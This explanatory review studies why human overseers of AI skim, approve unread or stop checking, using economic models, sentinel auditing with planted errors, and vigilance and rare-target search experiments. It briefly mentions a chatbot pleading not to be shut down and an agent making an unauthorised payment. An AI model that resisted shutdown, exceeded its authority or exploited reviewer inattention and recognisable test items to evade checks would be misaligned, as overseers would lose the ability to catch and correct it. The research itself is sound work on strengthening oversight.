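# Overseer Aversion: How Unpleasant, Eerie and Tedious Review Work Affects the Supervision of AI

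## What overseers of AI do, and how aversion could weaken their work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, software companies and public authorities use it to guard against errors that the system's builders failed to prevent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring the system and intervening in its operation. An overseer is a person assigned to do this. Reviewer is a wider term for anyone who does checking work, with or without AI, such as a financial auditor or a content moderator.

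Overseer aversion is a wish to avoid or shorten review because the work itself is unpleasant, whatever the reviewer's skill. A reviewer who feels this way may look less closely and pass errors they could have caught. Whether this happens is hard to test, because a poor review has several other possible causes and often leaves no trace.

### The main review jobs

Some reviewers label a model's outputs for use in training. A labeller might compare two answers to a question about a child's dose of paracetamol and mark the better one. The developer then trains for the kind of answer that labellers prefer, so a careless label can also make the model's answers to other questions worse.

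Others read transcripts after the event. These may be conversations between a user and a chatbot, or records of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with software tools. An agent's transcript is called a trace. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines a trace as the recorded sequence of the agent's inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and observations. A reviewer at an insurance company might read a claims-handling agent's trace to find the step where it accepted a claim without the required document.

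Approval work happens while the agent is running, as when a coding agent asks whether it may delete a folder and a programmer clicks yes or no. Often, though, the human decides at the end, when the agent presents finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) set up that situation in a laboratory in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six functions and decided when each function was ready to hand over. For two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not catch.

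Finally, testers deliberately send a model harmful requests and examine its responses, which is called red-teaming. The material can be extremely disturbing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that foreseeably generate it and lack adequate safeguards. Its preamble leaves room for red-teaming to assess whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence. Testers may then have to ask a system for such material and look at the result.

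### Three kinds of unpleasantness, and the shortcuts they invite

Tedious work is repetitive and turns up little, such as reviewing the two-hundredth request to run a harmless command. Distressing work shows suffering, cruelty or abuse. Content moderators have done comparable work for social media companies for years, and they report lasting harm from it. Eerie work unsettles the reviewer because something seems almost but not quite human, such as a synthetic face whose eyes move slightly wrongly or a chatbot that pleads in a nearly convincing voice not to be switched off. One job can combine all three. A person who reads a mental-health chatbot's logs may go through hours of small talk before reaching a user in despair, and the chatbot's reply may also be unsettling.

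The three kinds of aversion may affect reviewers differently. A bored reviewer's attention may drift without any decision to stop reading, while a reviewer who finds an image unbearable may look away deliberately. The effect of eeriness is harder to predict, because a strange transcript might repel one reader and hold another's attention.

A reviewer takes a shortcut when they record a review as done after inspecting less than it required. The main forms are skimming, approving work unread, and signing off early. Auditors call it premature sign-off when they mark a step complete without having done it. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. One said they scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

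The word "required" matters in that definition. Several of the interviewees skipped checks on low-stakes work because they judged them unnecessary, and for a rough draft they may well have been right. A brief look is a shortcut only if the review required more, and in much AI work nobody has written down what a review requires.

### Other reasons a review fails

A reviewer may be unable to see the error. In the coding experiment, self-described beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Results varied even more by task, with participants resolving the defect in 8% of attempts at the hardest task and 75% at the easiest. Greater willingness to check would not have closed all of that gap.

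Excessive trust is a separate problem. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output because a machine produced it, even when other evidence contradicts it. One interviewee described how this trust builds up: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Lack of time is another separate problem, since a hurried reviewer may distrust the system and know exactly what to look for, but still not get to it. Another interviewee admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. Employers can create the hurry, and Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward accepting AI outputs quickly over engaging with them critically.

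A reviewer shows aversion when they have the skill, the time and a healthy suspicion of the machine, but still cut the review short because doing it feels bad. The cleanest test would hold skill, time and suspicion fixed, vary only how unpleasant the work is, and measure how much people inspect. Interviews can rarely separate aversion from other causes. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that how closely they checked depended partly on their interest in the task, a factor closely related to tedium. One rejected the idea that they had failed to notice their own lapses and called it "more of a discipline problem". That could describe aversion, or equally someone who had weighed the effort against the likely gain and stopped.

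One cause can also lead to another. A person who finds checking tedious has a motive to believe that the machine is reliable, so what looks like misplaced trust may have started as boredom. Reid and colleagues describe a related mixture called oversight saturation, in which the volume of agent activity overwhelms reviewers, who then trust the agents too much and rubber-stamp repeated requests for approval. This rubber-stamping is approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less and less attention to requests after approving many harmless ones. It may involve dislike of the task, habit, or a fair estimate that the next request will be harmless too.

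Distinguishing aversion from lack of skill or time matters because the remedies differ. Training helps reviewers who cannot recognise a defect, and extra staff help those who have only forty seconds per case, but neither does much for a capable reviewer who has enough time and cannot bring themselves to read the next transcript.

### From unpleasant work to unseen errors

The case for taking aversion seriously depends on four claims: the work feels bad, the reviewer therefore inspects less, more errors pass as a result, and the records do not show it. Any one of these could be false. People often do unpleasant work conscientiously, and a professional might read a disturbing transcript more carefully because it is disturbing. Less inspection also might not let more errors through, if the reviewer skips only the steps that never found anything.

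The coding experiment offers some support for the link between inspection and errors. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing defects they had already found, so the comparison overstates the benefit of longer inspection. It also doesn't explain why the quicker participants spent less time.

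The last link makes the weakness hard to see. Whether a reviewer studies an agent's request for ten minutes or never opens it, the log shows the same approval, under the same name and at nearly the same time. Most requests are harmless, and for those nothing ever reveals whether the reviewer read them. The damage from a harmful request may surface months later in another department. Meanwhile, reviewers who skip the reading appear more productive than those who do it.

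Asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor substitute for a better record. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 silent-defect tasks they got wrong. Activity logs were little better. Typing speed and cursor movement did not separate caught defects from missed ones, though participants spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught a defect (62% against 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones, but these ratings had no consequences for them, and a reviewer whose job depends on appearing thorough has good reason to answer differently.

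### How to measure detection

Since the approval record is uninformative, researchers compare reviewers' decisions with the correct answers in cases where those are known. The hit rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer catches, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer passes as acceptable. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines these rates into two further quantities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explain them plainly. Sensitivity is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer. The criterion is where the overseer draws the line between them, or how much evidence of a problem it takes before they flag it; a high criterion means a low willingness to flag. In symbols, with H for the hit rate and F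 for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1.

Suppose that four reviewers each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. The figures are invented.

| Reviewer | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Correct decisions overall |
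|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 84% |
| Reluctant to flag | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 93% |
| Skims everything | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 81% |
| Reads half, approves the rest unread | 58% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 87% |

The reluctant reviewer and the skimmer miss the same number of errors, but for different reasons. The skimmer has trouble telling good work from bad. The reluctant reviewer can tell them apart as well as the careful reviewer, but wants much stronger evidence before raising a flag, perhaps because each flag means filling in a form and arguing with a colleague. Aversion could plausibly produce either pattern, depending on whether the person dislikes the reading or what happens after they find an error.

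The reviewer who reads only half the queue has the worst miss rate of the four but still makes more correct decisions overall than the careful one. Nine outputs in ten are sound, so someone who approved all 1,000 without opening any would be right 90% of the time. When errors are rare, judging reviewers by overall accuracy can therefore reward approving outputs unread, which oversight is supposed to prevent.

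Chen and colleagues found a real case in which measuring only the share of errors caught would have made a poor overseer look excellent, though their overseers were five language models, not people. The models judged recommendations that came with accounts, of varying length, of how another AI system had supposedly checked its work. They caught at least 99% of the planted errors whatever the length. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct answers to rejecting 96%.

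These measures show how a review went wrong, but they are much weaker evidence of why. A fall in sensitivity could come from ignorance, haste or disgust. Averages can also hide what the reviewer did. Someone who reads only half the queue, but judges those items by the same standard as a careful reviewer, will appear both less able to detect problems and more tolerant of them. To identify aversion, a researcher also needs a record of what the reviewer inspected and a way to vary how the work feels.

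### What effective oversight requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, for instance with a working stop button. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which risks exist and which action would avert them. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the record of a 2025 research seminar in Germany, lists the same four conditions.

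Aversion most directly affects an overseer's self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. That overseer lacks self-control, however good their intentions. Someone who could concentrate but is unwilling to make the effort lacks fitting intentions, even if they have all the knowledge and power they need. The same distinction seems to apply to distress, since a distressed reviewer may be unable to keep looking or may choose not to.

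The difference between being unwilling and being unable to pay attention has moral consequences. On this account a person is responsible for mitigating a risk only if they have power, knowledge and self-control, so an employer who designs a job that nobody could attend to cannot fairly blame the overseer for inattention. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, since few people could say when during a long shift they went from unwilling to unable. Either way, an overseer who has stopped reading soon lacks knowledge of the situation as well, even with every relevant fact on the screen.

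Sterz and colleagues list job design among the factors that help or hinder oversight, and recommend work that is motivating, satisfying and not overly demanding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design a critical but overlooked part of oversight.

European law mainly addresses what overseers know and what they have the power to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system safely. The article names automation bias as something they must be able to stay aware of, but it does not mention boredom, fatigue or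 distress. Because it concerns systems in use, it also does not cover most labelling for training or testing before release.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The technical standards that would help define "effectively" are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, only one had appeared by then, on quality management. Article 26 requires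 organisations that deploy high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers will have to decide whether that support includes making the work bearable.

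## Formal models of why a reviewer stops looking

An employer who cannot tell from the log whether a reviewer read an item can still pay for results. Economists call this a principal-agent problem: a principal hires an agent whose effort it cannot observe, and looks for a pay rule that gives the agent a reason to make the effort. These models describe what a perfectly rational reviewer would do, leaving out bias, fatigue and misplaced trust. In several recent models, the reviewer checks less as the AI gets better.

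### The price of attention when errors are rare

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described what they called the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI system is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything unread is nearly always right too, so the reviewer gains very little by checking carefully. Cachon said in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, a rational firm might respond by delaying the better system, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

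Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalised the result. In their model the AI's output is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, where 0 means submitting the AI's output unread. Effort costs the reviewer c(e), and each extra bit costs at least as much as the one before. If the AI has made an error, the reviewer finds and corrects it with probability q(e), which rises with effort, with diminishing returns, and reaches 1 at full effort. The final output is therefore correct with probability

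1 − p[1 − q(e)]

The employer's payment for the task may depend on whether the output was correct, but it cannot be negative. The reviewer chooses the effort e that maximises expected pay minus c(e).

The paper's simplest case sets q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. Suppose the reviewer earns a reward R for each correct output and values money at face value. Their expected payoff is

R[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

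A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate Rp and the cost at the rate e, so the reviewer stops at e = Rp. An employer who wants half of the AI's errors caught needs e = 0.5 and must set R at 0.5/p.

| AI error rate (p) | Reward per correct output needed for e = 0.5 | Expected pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 49.75 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 499.75 |

In every row, the reviewer's effort costs only 0.125 per task. Nearly all the rest of the money goes to the reviewer for outputs that the AI got right by itself. Yin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs, expected pay per task must grow at least in proportion to 1/p for any effort cost and detection curve of the general shape described above.

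Much depends on the rule that pay cannot be negative. Suppose that at p = 0.001 the employer pays a flat fee and fines the reviewer 500 for each wrong output the reviewer misses. The reviewer again chooses e = 0.5. The expected fine is 0.25 per task, so a fee of 0.375 would cover both the fine and the effort. But a single fine would equal the fees from more than 1,300 tasks, and few labellers could pay it.

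In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model jobs in general with the same limit on fines. A careful worker in their model always produces good output, while a worker who makes the minimum effort sometimes fails. To make care worthwhile, the wage for good output must be at least the extra cost of being careful divided by the chance that minimum effort fails. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier to produce and careful work only slightly easier, which raises this extra cost. Firms may then offer low-paid, low-effort jobs even where careful work would create more value overall.

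### Why spot checks do not solve the problem

Checking only a random sample saves the employer money on verification but not on wages, because errors are as rare in the sample as in the rest of the AI's output. Suppose the employer verifies one output in ten and pays only for the verified outputs that are correct. Effort becomes e = Rp/10, so the reward has to be ten times as large to get the same effort, and expected pay per task is unchanged. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a reviewer who opens nothing passes 99.9% of spot checks. Comparing reviewers' answers with their colleagues' doesn't help either, since someone who copies the AI will usually agree with everyone else.

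Yin and colleagues also consider more elaborate rules, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy. They conclude that, for a reviewer who values money at face value, expected pay must still grow at least in proportion to log(1/p) under any rule based only on accuracy. This bound is much weaker than one proportional to 1/p. When the error rate p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, 1/p grows a hundredfold and log(1/p) only threefold.

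The proof also assumes that one pay rule has to work at every error rate, and an employer who knows p can do better. At p = 0.001, a bonus of about 824 for a batch of 1,000 outputs with no errors makes e = 0.5 the reviewer's best choice, at an expected cost of about 0.50 per task. But this contract would be unattractive, because the employer would have to verify the whole batch, a reviewer who put in the desired effort would still lose the bonus 39% of the time, and one who read nothing would win it 37% of the time. The example suggests that the paradox applies most clearly to simple pay per item, and that more elaborate contracts avoid the high wage bill but require heavy verification and make pay depend largely on luck.

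### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to stop relying on the AI's natural mistakes. The employer slips planted test items into the queue, which are cases with known answers that show whether the reviewer catches an error. Labelling companies already use test items of various kinds. In this scheme, which the paper calls sentinel auditing, the AI's output on every planted item is deliberately wrong, and the reviewer earns a bonus b for each one they correct. If a share ρ of the queue consists of planted items, the reviewer's expected payoff is

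ρb·q(e) − c(e)

With the same simple functions as before, the reviewer chooses e = ρb, which does not depend on the AI's error rate p. A planted share of 0.05 and a bonus of 10 produce an effort of 0.5, for an expected bonus of 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the simple reward costs nearly 500 per task for the same effort, although planting errors also requires the employer to prepare them. A queue of 1,000 would contain about 50 planted errors and one real one. In effect, the bonus for planted errors motivates the reviewer, who then has an even chance of catching the real one.

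This works only if the reviewer cannot recognise the planted items. A reviewer who recognised them would put full effort into those and none into the rest, and the employer would see a perfect catch rate while every real error went through. Even partial recognition reduces effort. If the reviewer can tell from some feature of an item that it has only a 1% chance of being planted, their effort on it falls to 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Yin and colleagues think the safest planted items are real past mistakes that people have since corrected, because they look exactly like the AI's other mistakes. Deliberately altered outputs are easier to produce in bulk but may look odd.

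The model also has no false alarms, where a reviewer flags correct output as wrong. A reviewer either corrects an error or accepts the output, and earns the bonus only if the answer is right. In approval work, where a reviewer can only say yes or no, they could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. An employer would then also need to penalise false alarms, which the scheme does not do.

Yin and colleagues tested their method on data from a political survey and from protein research. They reported that, for equally precise estimates, it needed roughly 80% less money than the alternatives on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. The reviewers in these tests were simulated, though, and chose their effort by the model's rule, so the savings are what the scheme would achieve if people behaved as the model assumes.

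### Adding unpleasantness to the model

The cost c(e) can stand for anything that makes checking a burden, including time, tiredness and disgust. None of these models has a separate term for unpleasantness, but we could add one by multiplying the cost of effort by a number k, making it k·e²/2. The reviewer then chooses e = ρb/k under the planted-item scheme and e = Rp/k under the simple reward. If the work becomes twice as unpleasant (k = 2), effort under the planted-item scheme falls from 0.5 to 0.25 unless the employer doubles the bonus to 20.

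A multiplier seems a reasonable way to model tedium, where each further minute of reading is a little worse than the last. Distress may work differently, since someone who opens a picture of abuse suffers most of the harm at the first glance, however long they go on looking. The model represents this as a fixed penalty for opening the item. With a share of 0.05 and a bonus of 10, a reviewer gains at most 0.125 per item after subtracting the penalty for effort. They inspect an item exactly as thoroughly as before if the penalty for opening it is smaller than that gain, and leave it unopened if the penalty is larger. On these assumptions, a dull queue leads to skimming throughout, while a distressing queue leads to a mixture of full inspections and unopened items.

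The model also predicts that the effect of unpleasantness will be hard to detect where reviewers already have little reason to look. With a reward of 5 per correct output and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, effort is 0.005. Making the work twice as unpleasant reduces it to 0.0025, a difference too small for any realistic study to detect. A researcher who compared pleasant and unpleasant queues there might wrongly conclude that aversion did not matter.

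Low effort can come from low skill as well as from aversion. A reviewer who is half as good at spotting errors would also cut their effort from 0.5 to 0.25, because looking finds an error half as often. Training might therefore make people more willing to look as well as better at spotting errors, which makes skill and motivation harder to separate.

Cachon suggests in the Wharton discussion that inspection be made faster or easier, which would lower k. Knowledge at Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, which would help in this model too. Suppose the overall error rate is 1 in 1,000, but all the errors fall in a recognisable 1% of cases, where the AI is wrong one time in ten. A reward of 5 per correct output in those cases is then enough for e = 0.5, and the reviewer can safely ignore the rest.

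### Motives other than pay

People seem to look less when they expect to find less. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The same participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information, so blind trust in the AI probably doesn't explain the drop in effort. In an earlier model by Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people also made less effort as the AI improved, so much so that a better AI could lead to worse joint performance. These results don't show that reviewers care only about pay.

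Professional pride can enter the model in two ways. Some reviewers enjoy catching errors. If each catch is worth g to them, effort under the simple reward becomes e = (R + g)p, which still shrinks towards zero as the AI improves. Others take pride in doing the job properly, whether or not they find anything. If this adds m to the value of each unit of effort, then e = Rp + m, and effort never falls below m however good the AI becomes. Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms "alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails". In this model, that is true of pride in catches but need not be true of pride in thoroughness. Unpleasant work would weaken the effect of both. For a reviewer with m = 0.3, minimum effort would fall to 0.15 if the work became twice as unpleasant.

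In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, the economist Susan Athey argues that a firm may sometimes benefit from leaving a decision to a person, even if the AI would decide better, because people pay more attention when they are responsible for the decision.

Fear of blame resembles the fine discussed earlier, except that the employer does not have to collect it. A doctor who could lose their licence over a missed error may have far more at stake than any bonus. But the expected loss still depends on how often the AI errs. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and with no other reward for accuracy, the loss per missed error must be 500 to produce e = 0.5. If investigators trace only one missed error in ten to the reviewer, the loss must be 5,000. The paradox therefore probably describes labellers on piece rates better than licensed professionals who sign their work.

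*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models blame explicitly. The worker gains something when a task succeeds, loses something when it fails, and chooses between doing the task by hand, handing it to the AI and checking the result, and handing it over unchecked. A tiny difference in checking ability can change which option a worker chooses. Checking can also fall to exactly zero, because even the first moment of it takes effort in this model. In the example behind the paper's graphs, where the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, a worker of moderate ability (α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the paper's notation) stops checking once the AI's error rate drops below about 6%. Raising the loss from failure to 20 lowers that threshold to about 3%, so under heavier blame the worker still stops checking, but only once the AI is more reliable.

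### When knowing is itself the cost

In all these models, the reviewer skips the reading because it takes effort, and would look if it took no effort. But some people prefer not to know even when finding out is effortless. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) reviewed the evidence from economics and psychology in *Information Avoidance*. They count avoidance as active only if the person knows the information is available and would avoid it even if access were free. This excludes ignoring information to save mental effort, which economists call rational inattention.

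Saving effort cannot explain why some people pay to avoid learning medical test results. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff that the review describes, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had herpes simplex virus 1, and 16% did so for type 2, which most of them considered more serious.

Avoidance can also be subtler than refusing to look. In experiments from 1967, Brock and Balloun played speeches masked by static, which participants could clear by pressing a button repeatedly. Smokers were keener to clear the static from a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than from one that supported it. A reviewer could similarly keep a transcript open while paying little attention to the worst passages.

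Most of this evidence concerns people's own health, looks, money or beliefs, whereas a reviewer usually reads about strangers. The closest parallel is probably what researchers call moral wiggle room, where not knowing makes it easier to act selfishly or do nothing. For example, a reviewer who never reads a chatbot user's threat of suicide does not have to decide whether to alert someone, and one who never notices an agent's unauthorised payment does not have to report it to a manager who wanted the project finished.

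The model can also include this motive, again as an illustration. Here h is the burden on the reviewer of discovering an error, whether from distress or from the trouble that follows. Under the simple reward, effort becomes e = (R − h)p. If h is larger than R, the reviewer does not look at all, even if inspection is made quicker or easier.

Under the planted-item scheme, a more surprising prediction is that reviewers who dread what they might find look less when there is more to find. With a share of 0.05, a bonus of 10 and h = 4, effort is about 0.3 when the AI almost never errs and falls to zero when the AI is wrong in 8% of cases. If reviewers minded only the effort, the error rate would make no difference under this scheme. A researcher could test this by varying only the number of real violations in the queue, keeping the bonus and the reading time fixed. An employer who found this pattern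 would gain little from a faster interface and more from making the aftermath of a discovery easier, for instance by having someone else write the report.

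## Experiments on tedious checking

In the previous section's models, a reviewer who stops looking has decided to stop. But in experiments on monotonous checking, some people miss things despite trying hard, some cut the search short, and some notice the target just after pressing the wrong key. Only those who cut the search short could be showing aversion, and even they may instead have judged that looking longer was not worth it.

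### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips that indicated German submarines. According to *Workload Transition*, they had extensive training and obvious motivation, yet they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the clock test, published in 1948. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps and were asked to respond whenever it made a double jump. They caught fewer double jumps as time passed, with most of the decline in the first half-hour.

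Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many kinds of monitoring. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15% drop within 30 minutes on one monotonous task.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that watching for something that rarely happens is demanding, and that detection falls because the effort uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. Participants tend to rate these apparently easy tasks as hard work. Early researchers had thought instead that monotony made people drowsy.

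Measurements of blood flow in the brain offer some support for the idea that people run out of a mental resource. *Neuroergonomics* explains that blood flow slows over a watch as detection falls, but only in people who are actively working at the task and not in those who merely look at the same display, so sitting in front of a dull screen can't be the whole cause. The finding would also fit people gradually giving up, since people who only look at the display have no effort to withdraw.

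Mackworth's follow-up experiments suggest that the watchers could have done better. Detection stayed steady when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, which could have relieved either tiredness or boredom. It also stayed steady when an experimenter told them whether they had caught each double jump. Feedback doesn't provide rest, so at least part of the decline probably came from fading interest.

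These results apply to some AI oversight jobs more than others. In a vigilance test, a watcher who looks away for a second can miss the signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical images stay on the screen until the reader moves on. An agent's transcript does too. A person supervising a live agent that acts without waiting for approval is more like the radar operator. Laboratory vigilance tasks also tend to be duller and lighter than office work, where people switch between duties.

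### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the targets stay on the screen. This is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, using pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

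Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked whether people really fail to see the rare targets. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 pictures, with no time limit, for tools such as a hammer or a saw among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The researchers told them to treat the task like airport security and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically. Ten participants could not change an answer, and their results appear below. The last two columns apply the first section's formulas for sensitivity and criterion to the group averages.

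| Pictures containing a tool | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The miss rate tripled while sensitivity barely changed. The false-alarm rates are based on a handful of errors, so the exact values are rough, but the pattern agrees with the wider literature. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the criterion, with little change in sensitivity, as a consistent finding. On these measures, the searchers resemble the reviewer in the first section who can tell good work from bad but is reluctant to flag the bad work.

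Raising the criterion can be perfectly sensible. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the criterion that gives the most correct answers is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of pictures with a target. At a sensitivity of 3.7, this is 0 when half the pictures contain a tool and about 1.05 when 2% do. The participants raised their criterion by about 0.8, less than someone who cared only about being right as often as possible. The effect therefore doesn't require any dislike of the task. It becomes a fault when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with a bomb in a suitcase. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the best criterion at 2% goes back to 0.

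The other ten participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, they missed 27% of the tools when tools were rarest, much like the first group. After corrections, they missed only 10%. Nearly all the corrections (94%) were of missed tools, so many of these misses were slips. The participants had seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. They were able and willing to look, and needed a chance to correct their answer rather than more motivation.

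An overseer who clicks "approve" on one harmless command after another might make the same kind of slip. Such slips are less likely in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff's participants spent under three seconds per picture on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A large study of radiologists found no significant effect of prevalence on their accuracy.

Other misses happen because people look at less. Eye-tracking studies show that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer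 than 0.15%. Serious failures of a good AI system could easily be that rare.

### What feedback and rewards can change

If people miss rare targets because they cannot see them, better incentives or information should make little difference. In line with this, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that six of the seven changes Wolfe and colleagues made to the task did not increase detection of rare targets. These included having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. The change that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback after each answer, then return to rare targets without feedback. False alarms rose too, which suggests that the bursts made people more willing to say "yes" more than they improved people's ability to see targets.

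Professional training does not remove the problem. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. They evidently had some ability they were not using in the first three sets. Airports use a similar idea when they insert images of fake threats into real screening.

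Feedback can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards in which people were more reluctant to report a hazard when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback on their answers. Experiments on identifying abnormal blood cells showed the same pattern in novices and experts. A likely reason is that accurate feedback teaches people how rare the target is, so they come to expect that the next answer will be "absent". Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found a prevalence effect, but they told participants beforehand how common the tools would be.

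The content of the feedback therefore matters a lot. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers reversed the usual effect and made people too ready to report cancer. An employer who tells overseers each week that 99.8% of their approvals were correct might unintentionally teach them to look less. Telling them about the errors they missed could have the opposite effect.

Rewards help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* compared equal rewards for all targets with unequal ones and found that unequal rewards helped people detect the rare targets quickly and accurately. But when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger influence. People can evidently search harder for something rare when rewarded for it, so inability does not fully explain why they miss rare targets. The results do not show whether enough money would remove the effect.

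### Choosing the easier task

None of these search experiments measured whether people disliked searching. Experiments on mental effort come closer, because participants choose between an easier and a harder task. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) showed 43 people two decks of cards on a screen and had them draw 500 times from whichever deck they chose. Each card showed a number. If it was blue, participants said whether it was below five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour usually stayed the same from one draw to the next. In the other it usually changed, so participants had to keep switching between the two questions.

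Participants chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. A wish to finish early doesn't explain this preference, because the researchers had told participants that the session would last an hour whatever they did. Avoiding mistakes doesn't explain it alone either, because 14 participants made proportionally more errors with the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time. Even the 12 who said they had noticed no difference between the decks chose the easier one 71% of the time, so people may favour less demanding work without deciding to.

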